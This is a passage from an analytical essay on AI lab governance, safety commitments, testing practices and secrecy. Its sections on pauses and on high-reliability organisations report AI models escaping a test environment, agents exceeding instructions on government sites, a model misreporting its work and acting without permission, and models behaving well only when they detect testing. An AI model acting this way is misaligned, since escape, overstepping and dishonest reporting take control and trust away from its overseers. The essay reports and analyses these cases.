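The omission matters more because lab leaders' forecasts are now close to the Charter's two-year trigger. Amodei had suggested 2026 or 2027, and Not For Private Gain cites an interview in which Altman expected OpenAI to have AGI internally by the end of 2026. OpenAI could still decide that no competitor is close enough, or safe enough, to deserve its help, but it has published no procedure for making that judgement.

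### Changes in the mission's wording

The Charter was largely about what OpenAI would do as AGI approached, while Altman's 2026 principles are mostly about putting useful AI in as many hands as possible. He defends buying huge amounts of computing power as a way to achieve that. The term AGI appears 12 times in the Charter and only twice in the principles, which are about twice as long. That count is poor evidence that Altman expects less from the technology, because he also uses the terms "superintelligence" and "truly general AI" in the principles.

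OpenAI's tax filings show similar changes. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares the nine annual forms. In the earliest, OpenAI said it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly, but that sentence was gone by 2020. In the form for 2024, made public in November 2025, OpenAI cut the mission to one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The mission no longer mentioned safety or being "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

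Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies non-profit accountability at Tufts University, thinks the change is a sign that OpenAI now puts profit above safety. The missing word is weak evidence, because the new sentence closely follows the mission in the 2018 Charter, and OpenAI says it only rephrased the same goal. The removal of the phrase about financial return supports his argument better, because OpenAI dropped it while giving investors uncapped shares, and the phrase would have been hard to defend afterwards.

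### DeepMind's ethics board

DeepMind's founders asked for outside control before OpenAI existed. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders persuaded Google to set up an ethics board. The Economist's magazine 1843 reported in 2019 that a written agreement would put the board in charge of any AGI that DeepMind built. Google never published the members' names. According to the New York Times, the board met only once, in 2015, at Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk helped found OpenAI a few months later.

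DeepMind's leaders then negotiated for years to become more independent of Google, which ended the talks in spring 2021. That May, the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's leaders had proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure like those non-profits use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Ethical review of DeepMind's work went to a council of mostly senior Google executives.

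Like the physicists at Los Alamos, DeepMind's founders negotiated before they signed up, but once they sold the company they had no good way to enforce the promise. The ethics board stopped meeting long before anything like AGI existed for it to control. DeepMind could hardly leave, because it lost £477 million in 2019 and relied on Google for money and computing power.

### Anthropic's trust and its revised promises

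Anthropic's founders had seen OpenAI's controls from the inside and tried something different. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and in September 2023 it announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees hold no shares in Anthropic and choose some of its directors, and the number they choose rises over time to a majority. By May 2025 they had chosen two: Jay Kreps, who runs a software company, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

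The trust's powers have limits. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, though Anthropic did not say how large when it announced the trust. The trustees also can't dismiss Amodei themselves. They would have to rely on the directors they chose to do it, and those directors could face a staff revolt like the one OpenAI's board faced. Anthropic's staff own much more valuable shares than OpenAI's did in 2023, so they would have even more to lose from a crisis.

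Anthropic has weakened one of its central promises. In its 2023 safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced this with a commitment to consider a delay if it was leading the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on.

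Someone who believes the stakes are high could make this argument, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A commitment to pause matters most when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, and Anthropic changed its commitment in the same month it raised $30 billion from investors. The policy requires the board to consult the trust about such changes, but gives the trustees no veto.

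Anthropic's leaders did keep another costly promise that month when they refused the Pentagon's terms, and no outside board had to make them. Together, the two decisions suggest that Anthropic's promises have so far depended more on its leaders' beliefs than on its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 makes the trust more important. The existential risk warning in its filing will make it harder for investors to complain later that they weren't told. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose, and in a listed company they may need as much as $2 million in shares to do so. Anthropic was never a charity, so it has no equivalent of the attorneys general who forced OpenAI to keep some of its controls. The trustees are not publicly known to have opposed Amodei on anything that mattered to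 him, so nobody can know yet whether shareholders and staff would let them win.

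## Do labs become more careful as the stakes rise?

In September 2026 OpenAI released three models, cancelled the release of a fourth and paused the training of its most advanced models. The quick releases fit Vaughan's theory of drift, in which each launch that ends without disaster makes the next one easier to approve. The cancellation and the pause fit the research on high-reliability organisations, where danger keeps people alert. Boards and trusts have rarely forced a lab to be cautious, so the best evidence is in ordinary decisions about how long to test a model, when to release it and when to stop.

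### The argument for drift

In September 2026 Barkett and colleagues made the fullest case so far that labs are drifting towards disaster. They describe four mechanisms and trace them through the Challenger launch, the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

- **Production pressure.** When Airbus announced a new model, Boeing modified its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, which was quicker and spared airlines the cost of simulator training. Larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. It gradually gave the software more power and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable.
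- **False assurance from past success.** The example here is NASA's growing tolerance of damaged seals on the shuttle.
- **Structural secrecy.** Operators at Three Mile Island had handled small faults informally for years, without reporting them. When a valve stuck open, they misread what the reactor was doing.
- **Weakening of independent oversight.** Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the US aviation regulator, whose managers overruled their own engineers.

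Barkett and colleagues find all four in AI labs at once. The labs are racing each other, and so are their governments. When a model passes its tests and causes no visible harm, people count this in favour of both the model and the tests. Safety teams and product teams have different information, and the labs write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks. NASA and Boeing drifted away from procedures built up over decades, whereas the labs are still working out their standards.

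The paper can't show how often drift ends in disaster, because all three of its cases ended that way. Its authors chose them for their thorough records, which organisations that escape disaster seldom leave. They also concede that "consistency is not proof". Resignations by safety researchers and repeated changes of policy would fit both drift and a lab that was learning under difficult conditions. People in AI labs also know far more about these dangers than their counterparts at NASA or Boeing did, though Barkett and colleagues doubt that knowing is enough.

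They do suggest telling learning from drift by checking whether a lab changes its rules in response to new information about safety or to what its competitors do.

### Shorter tests and looser rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to look for dangerous abilities in a new model. GPT-4 had received about six months of testing, and one tester recalled that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months in. Someone testing o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, said testing had been more thorough when the technology was less important. The Washington Post had reported in 2024 that OpenAI squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into about a week and invited staff to the launch party before testing began.

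OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A modest upgrade to a familiar model may well need less testing time than GPT-4 did. But automated tests mostly check for known dangers, and extra time is most useful for finding unforeseen ones.

In April 2025, OpenAI loosened its rule for releasing models. Its 2023 framework allowed release only if a model's risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The new version allowed OpenAI to reduce its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, to announce the reduction, and to stay more protective than the other developer.

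A reasonable argument for this is that withholding a dangerous ability protects few people once it is available elsewhere. But if every lab had such a clause, each could lower its safeguards until they were only slightly better than those of the least careful lab. Anthropic had put a similar provision in its policy in October 2024.

These clauses do badly on the test that Barkett and colleagues propose, because they give a competitor's behaviour as the reason for lowering a safeguard. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to replace its commitment to pause also does badly, because the company cited competitors to justify it. OpenAI's tighter controls in the summer and autumn of 2026 do better, because they followed failures of its own systems. In this small sample, the labs loosened their rules because of competitors and tightened them because of incidents.

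METR found that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report understated how fast AI was accelerating the company's research, but this is a weaker sign of drift. The public version left out most of the doubts, much as summaries at NASA did. However, Anthropic showed METR a fuller version, which a company trying to hide the problem would be unlikely to do.

### David Robinson's case against trial and error

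David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) quotes his view that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough".

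Other former lab employees agreed with that, but Robinson thought the cause was more fundamental than missing rules or laws. He argued that Silicon Valley had succeeded through extreme confidence, and that its culture lacks the humility dangerous technology requires. He had written many of OpenAI's rules himself, so he had no obvious reason to understate what rules can do.

He mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing models step by step and correcting problems as they appear, which he called trial and error. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his claim that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He pointed to OpenAI's security failures that summer. In one, after the company had strengthened its controls,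 a monitoring system warned staff about a model in training but didn't shut the model down as designed.

Robinson then quoted Christiano, the OpenAI Foundation's new director, who had written that rapid progress carried a real risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control in the very near future. Robinson argued that if Christiano is right, labs can no longer rely on trial and error. A lab may not get the chance to correct such a mistake, so it has to get things nearly right the first time and can't count on a few heroic employees to rescue the situation afterwards.

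*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the staffer wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with several layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that an ordinary human error can't lead to disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he had never met a colleague with experience of safety in aviation, nuclear power or the financial system. He also thought labs needed a new science of alignment before building much stronger models, because nobody has a complete definition of alignment and a model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

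Many of the comments 爱范儿 collected were about Robinson's shares in OpenAI. Some people wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much stock they had sold. That would be useful to know, but it has little bearing on whether trial and error is safe. His most practical complaint is the missing expertise, which a lab could address fairly quickly by hiring.

According to Constantin, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Most of these measures are corrections made after failures, which is the method Robinson was criticising. The last one answers his criticism if OpenAI can tell in advance how much capability it can safely manage.

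### The case for learning by release

OpenAI defended its method in a March 2025 document that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company said it had once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump. It could prepare for that only by practicing on weak systems, treating them with more caution than they seemed to need, and it said this was why it had withheld GPT-2. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of gradually more useful systems, so the way to make the next system safe was to "learn from the current system".

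There is some evidence that labs can make their systems safer by learning from incidents. OpenAI reports that it paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after several incidents and turned the failures into new tests. As its systems did better on those tests, they also behaved more safely in real use. Engineers could hardly have written the same tests beforehand, because they would have had to imagine the failures.

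Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, disputed OpenAI's account of it as a mistake that the company later outgrew. He said OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned, which made it an early case of iterative deployment. Fortune (2025) reports that his larger objection was that OpenAI's document favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. NASA demanded the same level of proof from Thiokol's engineers the night before Challenger's launch.

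The disagreement between Robinson and OpenAI depends partly on how quickly failures become more damaging. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each generation of models fails half as often as the last because the lab has learned from its mistakes, but each failure does three times as much damage. The expected damage then rises by half each generation and is more than seven times as high after five. The lab would be right that it was learning, but the danger would still be growing, as Robinson argues. If each failure did less than twice as much damage as before, the expected damage would fall. This calculation assumes that the lab can learn from its failures, so it doesn't apply once a failure is bad enough that nobody can learn from it.

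Delay also has disadvantages. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was the need for defences against other AI. But he added that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

It is also uncertain how much of a nuclear plant's discipline a lab could copy. Engineers of dangerous systems check a design against a detailed specification, and the specification against what people need. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* says that in one sense there are obviously none, and gives the example of an AGI told to do what Jeff Bezos did and make $250 billion. Nobody could specify in advance everything such a system should do. Robinson's call for a new science of alignment suggests he saw this difficulty too.

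Engineers in these fields also investigate near misses thoroughly and try to break their own systems, and neither practice needs a specification. Kroll and colleagues dispute the idea that AI is so new its makers must invent safety from scratch. They reject the focus on extinction that drives many people in AI safety, yet their advice is close to Robinson's. They want senior jobs for safety staff, an end to constant rushing, and a respected place for "curmudgeons" who habitually look for what is wrong. A lab could therefore adopt much of this programme without first settling how large the danger is.

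### Pauses and withheld models

Labs have sometimes been cautious even when it put them at a real disadvantage. Anthropic had an early version of Claude working by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it didn't want to start a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and won most of the public's attention. In April 2026, Anthropic limited a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations so that they could fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools.

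OpenAI halted model development twice in three months. The first halt came in July 2026, after one of its models broke out of a test environment. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was pausing frontier training and shifting resources towards safety. *AI #179 Part 2*, another of Mowshowitz's newsletters, reproduces a reporter's notes in which Altman says that OpenAI had permanently deactivated the model.

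The second halt followed reports that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and reports that it expected to have to pause again. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company resumed reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) and internal use of its most advanced systems after barring frontier training from the internet. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, the suspension lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October.

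Eleven days is a noticeable loss in a race this close, but it is short compared with stoppages in other dangerous industries. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for well over a year, though only after two crashes had killed everyone on board. Both of OpenAI's halts also came after its models had misbehaved outside the company. The halts show that OpenAI responds to failures, which Robinson never denied.

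The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of vigilance, because OpenAI acted on its own test results before any customer had used the model, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, calls the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

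Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra didn't require much sacrifice from OpenAI. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, so it had plenty to sell. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about a month after the cancelled model was due. OpenAI also announced the cancellation the day before AI executives met President Trump (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026), when it was useful to look responsible.

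Comparing a new model with the previous one is also an uncertain standard. It stops a release that is clearly worse, but a more capable model that deceives users as often as the last one may still do more harm.

### Thresholds and proposed limits

Safety frameworks are meant to make a lab's caution depend less on its mood at the time. In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

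A model that crosses a threshold can still be released. OpenAI gave both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra a Critical rating for their cyber abilities, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that its tests supported the rating. OpenAI released both models with safeguards. How much the framework restrains OpenAI therefore depends on whether its leaders think the safeguards are good enough.

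On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The announcement was cautious in that it relied on forecasts "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Unlike NASA's managers, Anthropic did not wait for proof of danger. But it made the statement in a securities filing, where playing down a risk can be expensive. It had introduced Claude Fable 5.2 the day before, and it announced no pause.

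On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their proposal is a much stronger commitment than a promise to test each model, though it depends on other labs agreeing.

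Their suggested metric, which came from Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower scores, so a limit would bar labs from going below a set score.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures four days later and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A lab that had reached the limit could still use reinforcement learning to make its model better at difficult tasks without improving its predictions of text. This problem is serious because reinforcement learning was among the work OpenAI had suspended for safety reasons in September.

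| Decision | What it cost the lab |
|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back an early Claude, 2022 | The chance to launch before ChatGPT |
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General sales of its most capable model |
| OpenAI retires the model from the July 2026 incident | A trained model, and some weeks of work |
| OpenAI pauses training, September 2026 | 11 days |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | A better product for about a month |
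| Anthropic says it has met its research threshold, November 2026 | Possible alarm among investors, but no announced delay |
| Altman and Brockman propose shared limits, November 2026 | Nothing unless other labs agree |

The largest commercial sacrifice in the table may be the earliest, made when Anthropic was small and the technology much weaker. But nobody knew in 2022 how valuable a chatbot would be, so Anthropic may not have realised how much it was giving up.

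### How the labs compare with high-reliability organisations

The labs do best at reporting small failures. OpenAI warned federal agencies about its agents' behaviour even though the incidents did not appear to involve private information, and Anthropic admitted that a configuration error had switched off some of its safeguards. But OpenAI did not disclose the summer's incidents on government websites until late September, and the outside evaluator Transluce reported an attempted hack that OpenAI had not confirmed. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, so the labs may have reported some of these failures to comply with the law.

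Barkett and colleagues recommend a system like the one in American aviation, where people can report mistakes anonymously and without blame. A shared system would also make labs easier to compare. OpenAI's record looks bad partly because so much of it is public. Google DeepMind has reported fewer problems, but it may have had fewer or may have said less about them. Edmondson's hospital units were hard to compare for the same reason.

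The labs are about halfway to giving staff the authority to stop work. Researchers' objections led OpenAI to drop GPT-6.1 Astra, so staff warnings can now change a release. But the researchers had to persuade their leaders first, whereas the crew on an aircraft carrier's deck can stop work themselves. The model had also already failed measurable tests. The case would have been harder if someone had only had a bad feeling about the model, as Boisjoly did about the cold before the Challenger launch.

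The labs are weakest on the independence of safety staff. Barkett and colleagues recommend that safety teams report to people who are not responsible for launch dates, with a power to halt releases that those people can't override. OpenAI did nearly the reverse in July 2026 when it put its safety teams under a research leader. Its Safety and Security Committee can stop a release but depends on the company for information. Embedded evaluators such as METR can publish criticism but can't stop a release.

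## Is the cause fear of the technology, or money, rivalry and growth?

A lab that stops publishing its training methods may fear what others would build with them, or it may want to keep its customers. Either motive could explain the decision, so the decision alone is poor evidence of the cause. Organisations that had only one of these motives are more informative.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that people withhold results because they expect others to misuse them or to build AGI carelessly. Another is commercial rivalry, since a result is worth more while competitors lack it. A third is size, because large organisations need approval procedures and have more to lose from embarrassment, whatever their staff believe. The last is that governments want to keep results from other countries, or that labs fear foreign spies.

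| Explanation | What a lab withholds | When | Which labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in danger | Whatever could cause harm, even if competitors have no use for it | When a result looks dangerous, until defences exist | Those whose people are most afraid, with or without a product |
| Commercial rivalry | Methods that competitors could use, and findings that make its products look bad | After a rival's success, or once the lab starts selling access | Those in the lead, since a lab that is behind may gain from openness |
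| Size | A little of everything, because more people have to approve it | Gradually, as staff numbers grow | The largest |
| State security | Model weights, and anything useful to foreign armies or spies | After a theft or a government request | All labs in the same country, whatever they sell |

Size is the easiest of these explanations to test, and it explains secrecy poorly. Google had tens of thousands of employees when its researchers published the transformer in 2017, while Safe Superintelligence was tiny and made job candidates give up their phones. OpenAI was already secretive when Hao's profile appeared in early 2020, years before it had thousands of staff. Growth better explains other changes, such as formal planning and an influx of people who care less about the founding mission. It may also encourage secrecy inside a lab, since every new employee is another possible leaker.

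### A research group with nothing to sell

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about publishing dangerous work. MIRI had no product to protect and spent only about $7.4 million in 2020, so neither sales nor size can explain the policy.

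In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), its executive director, Nate Soares, explained why he favoured long delays before publishing research. MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions, such as what it means to aim a powerful system at a goal. Soares thought the results might resemble interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors. It makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing similar ideas would be harmless. But the results might also resemble probability theory. Nobody has to think much about probability to run a program that recognises cats, yet researchers relied on it when they invented machine learning. Ideas like that could speed up the arrival of AGI, and Soares thought it very hard to know in advance which kind an idea was.

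Danger was only one of the motives for MIRI's secrecy policy. Its researchers had noticed themselves shying away from ideas they had not yet checked for possible misuse, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Soares also thought that half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders and took too long to explain. He expected the policy to make it harder to hire people, raise money and get useful criticism, and he thought MIRI would feel most of these effects in full. MIRI had nothing to sell, but he said these drawbacks had kept it from adopting the policy years earlier, and that money was now less of a constraint.

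Secrecy may also protect weak research from criticism. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the secret project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", and he wasn't sure whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the problem or the theory. Outside experts might have helped him find out. But MIRI announced the failure itself, which a group using secrecy to protect its reputation would probably not have done.

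MIRI's staff have since become more alarmed and much more vocal. In an autumn 2023 poll, its researchers' median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, because technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction. By June 2026, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), it was publishing news and commentary seven days a week, campaigning for a global halt to frontier AI development, and about to present six papers on AI governance at a workshop.

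None of this would help anyone build AGI, so it doesn't conflict with the reasoning of 2018. People who fear the technology have reason to hide dangerous methods and to publicise the danger. If a lab keeps quiet about both its methods and the harm its products do, fear can explain only its silence about the methods.

### Meta's change of course

Meta is close to the opposite case, because its leaders had played down the danger. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." In a manifesto that July, Mark Zuckerberg argued that most safety objections to open models were unfounded, as Time reported. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes two of his arguments. He thought that releasing any one model "isn't giving away a massive advantage", because the field would stay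 competitive, and that open models were safer, since governments and large institutions would have similar models and more computing power than criminals. He also gave the commercial reason that Meta, unlike its rivals, did not make its money by selling access to models.

A year later Zuckerberg sounded more cautious. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced. This could be a sincere change of mind, but Meta's business was changing as well. Griffin and Wagner (2026) report in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* that the company's Llama models had disappointed Silicon Valley, and that it hired a new research team and began to favour proprietary models that it could charge people to use.

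On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model small enough for a personal computer, and promised to release the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. If fear had been the main reason for such decisions, Meta should have become more closed as its models improved. In an essay published the same day, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg said he was surprised that so many AI developers talked of "doom", and argued that concentrated control was the greater danger. Fortune (2026) reported that he presented American open models as an answer to those of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot.

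Meta has not gone back to releasing the weights of all its models. When it launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would release the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In October it introduced its strongest models, Muse Wonder, and kept them closed. A few days later it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which was probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, according to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026).

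Keeping the newest models closed and giving away an older one could be a form of caution. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model met the release thresholds in the company's safety framework. Zuckerberg had also promised that an independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

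The licence looks more commercial. Lambert explains that a company deploying the model needs a separate agreement with Meta if its whole business makes more than $20 million a month. This rule affects cloud companies that want to resell the model, but it would not stop a criminal from running it on a rented server. The licence also bans some uses, though Meta is unlikely to be able to enforce the ban on someone who has downloaded the weights.

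Meta's changes therefore fit its business interests better than its stated fears. They also show that a company can come to guard its best models even if its leaders have little fear of human extinction. Anthropic's leaders are much more afraid, and the company has never released the weights of a Claude model, while Meta has released the weights of some of its models. That difference matches the two companies' beliefs, but it also matches their businesses. Anthropic depends on selling access to its models, while Meta earns most of its money from advertising and can afford to give a model away.

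### Chinese labs and national rivalry

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that his company's goal was AGI, which he thought might take two, five or ten years. DeepSeek nevertheless published its methods and released its weights. Liang argued that a closed model gives only a temporary advantage, and that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work. A lab can therefore believe that AGI is near without becoming secretive. But Liang spoke about AGI mainly as an opportunity, so his example doesn't show what a lab that feared AGI would do.

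DeepSeek was also behind the leading American labs. Companies in that position often gain from openness, because they have less to give away and a free model wins users who would otherwise pay the leader. A downloadable model also suits foreign customers who don't want to send their data to China. Lambert finds that Western open models are far more widely adopted than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, so Chinese labs have reason to offer something extra.

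Chinese labs were still releasing open-weight models in 2026, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in August. Lambert wrote in October that, without two new American releases, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. But in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company was aiming for superintelligence, and it kept its largest model, Qwen3-Max, closed while releasing the weights of smaller ones. If more Chinese labs close their best models as they catch up, that will support the commercial explanation.

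National rivalry can favour openness or secrecy. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg published an essay asking for lower American barriers to open models so that they could compete better with China's. In the same essay, he praised American controls on selling advanced chips to China. He also defended training models on other models' answers, which Anthropic had accused DeepSeek of doing. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reports that he wanted to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". That principle would benefit Meta, which is trying to catch up.

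Direct government orders are easier to interpret. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut its foreign staff off from the company's own models. No lab had asked for this, so commercial rivalry can't explain the restriction. But such orders came too late to have caused the secrecy about GPT-4 or Google's 2023 limits on publishing.

### Was the withheld material dangerous, profitable or both?

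| What the organisation withheld | Dangerous to publish? | Useful to competitors? | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research, from 2018 | Possibly, but nobody could tell | Possibly, but MIRI had no sales to lose | Danger, and a wish to work faster |
| The full GPT-2 model, 2019 | Somewhat | Not very, since OpenAI had published the method | Danger, though critics suspected publicity |
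| How OpenAI built GPT-4, 2023 | Only indirectly, by helping others build strong models | Very | Rivalry first, by Sutskever's account |
| DeepMind's "strategic" papers | In most cases probably not | Yes, at least for six months | Rivalry |
| OpenAI's unwelcome economic findings | No | Not very | Reputation |
| Anthropic's redacted evidence on research speed, 2026 | Possibly, by speeding up AI research | Yes | Danger and rivalry both fit |
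| Weaknesses in encryption, December 2026 | Yes | Not very | Danger and state security |
| The weights of Muse Wonder, 2026 | Possibly | Yes | Rivalry |

Safety and commercial motives are hardest to tell apart in research on methods for making AI more capable. If AGI would be both extremely valuable and extremely dangerous, so would a method that brings it much closer. The more firmly a lab's leaders believe in AGI, the more often their safety and commercial reasons will apply to the same research.

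### The mission as a justification, and fear as marketing

Karen Hao's explanation combines belief and ambition. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the book that followed her 2020 profile, she argues that OpenAI's mission may have begun as sincere idealism but became a formula for gathering talent, money and power. If OpenAI had to build AGI before someone worse did, it needed enormous models, enormous sums of money to build them, and secrecy to keep its lead. The mission was also vague enough for leaders to reinterpret it whenever they needed to.

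In *Cracking the 'Empire of AI'*, an interview with Brodsky, Hao says OpenAI's leaders came to the same strategy of scaling in different ways. Sutskever believed that a large enough neural network would develop humanlike intelligence, while Altman saw scale as the fastest route to dominance. Brockman concentrated on the engineering that scaling required.

One strength of Hao's argument is that it doesn't require anyone to be lying. It also fits the way OpenAI raised its money. But a mission that can justify anything doesn't explain any particular decision well. In October 2022, for instance, Altman proposed releasing a model openly to get ahead of a competitor. Meta's recent secrecy suggests that a company can keep its best models closed without a mission like OpenAI's.

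A harsher charge is that talk of danger is marketing. *The Openness of AI* (Harrison, Mulyar and colleagues, 2023) argues that companies cite safety when they close off their technology but often do it to stay ahead of competitors. It quotes Britt Paris, a disinformation researcher at Rutgers University, who thought OpenAI was trying to profit from "panic around AI" when it held back GPT-2. Mulyar and co-author Brandon Duderstadt founded Nomic, a company known for open models, so they have a commercial interest of their own. Still, warnings that a product might end the world do make it sound powerful, and strict safety rules can be harder on small competitors than on large ones.

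Zuckerberg raised a related objection when he wrote that he could not understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs "would rush to build that future". People at the labs usually answer that someone else will build it anyway. That answer is coherent, but someone who simply wants to get rich could give the same one.

Better evidence of sincerity comes from people such as Kokotajlo and Coxon, who were both willing to give up valuable shares for their beliefs. Private messages are also useful evidence, because warnings meant as marketing would have to reach the public. Sutskever had already raised the danger privately in 2016. Coxon said that executives were more frightened in private than in public, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the fear were marketing.

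These sacrifices show that some individuals mean what they say. They are weaker evidence about companies, because a founder can sincerely fear AGI and also notice that saying so impresses investors. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is probably the best evidence about a company, because Anthropic risked losing a lot of business, though it also gained public support.

### How the causes feed one another

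Belief in AGI can itself attract money. To use invented numbers, suppose an investor thinks that the first company to build AGI would be worth $5 trillion, and that a particular lab has a one in five chance of being that company if AGI arrives within ten years. If the investor puts the chance of AGI by then at 2%, that prospect alone makes the lab worth $20 billion. If the investor raises the chance to 20%, the lab is worth $200 billion with the same staff and products.

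Money and belief then lead people to start rival labs. DeepMind's success worried the people who founded OpenAI, and people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. Each new lab made it easier for the others to argue that stopping would achieve nothing, as Anthropic did when it replaced its commitment to pause. The labs spent the money on computing power, which improved their models and made AGI seem even closer. Secrecy probably makes the rivalry worse, because a lab that doesn't know how far its rivals have got may assume they are ahead.

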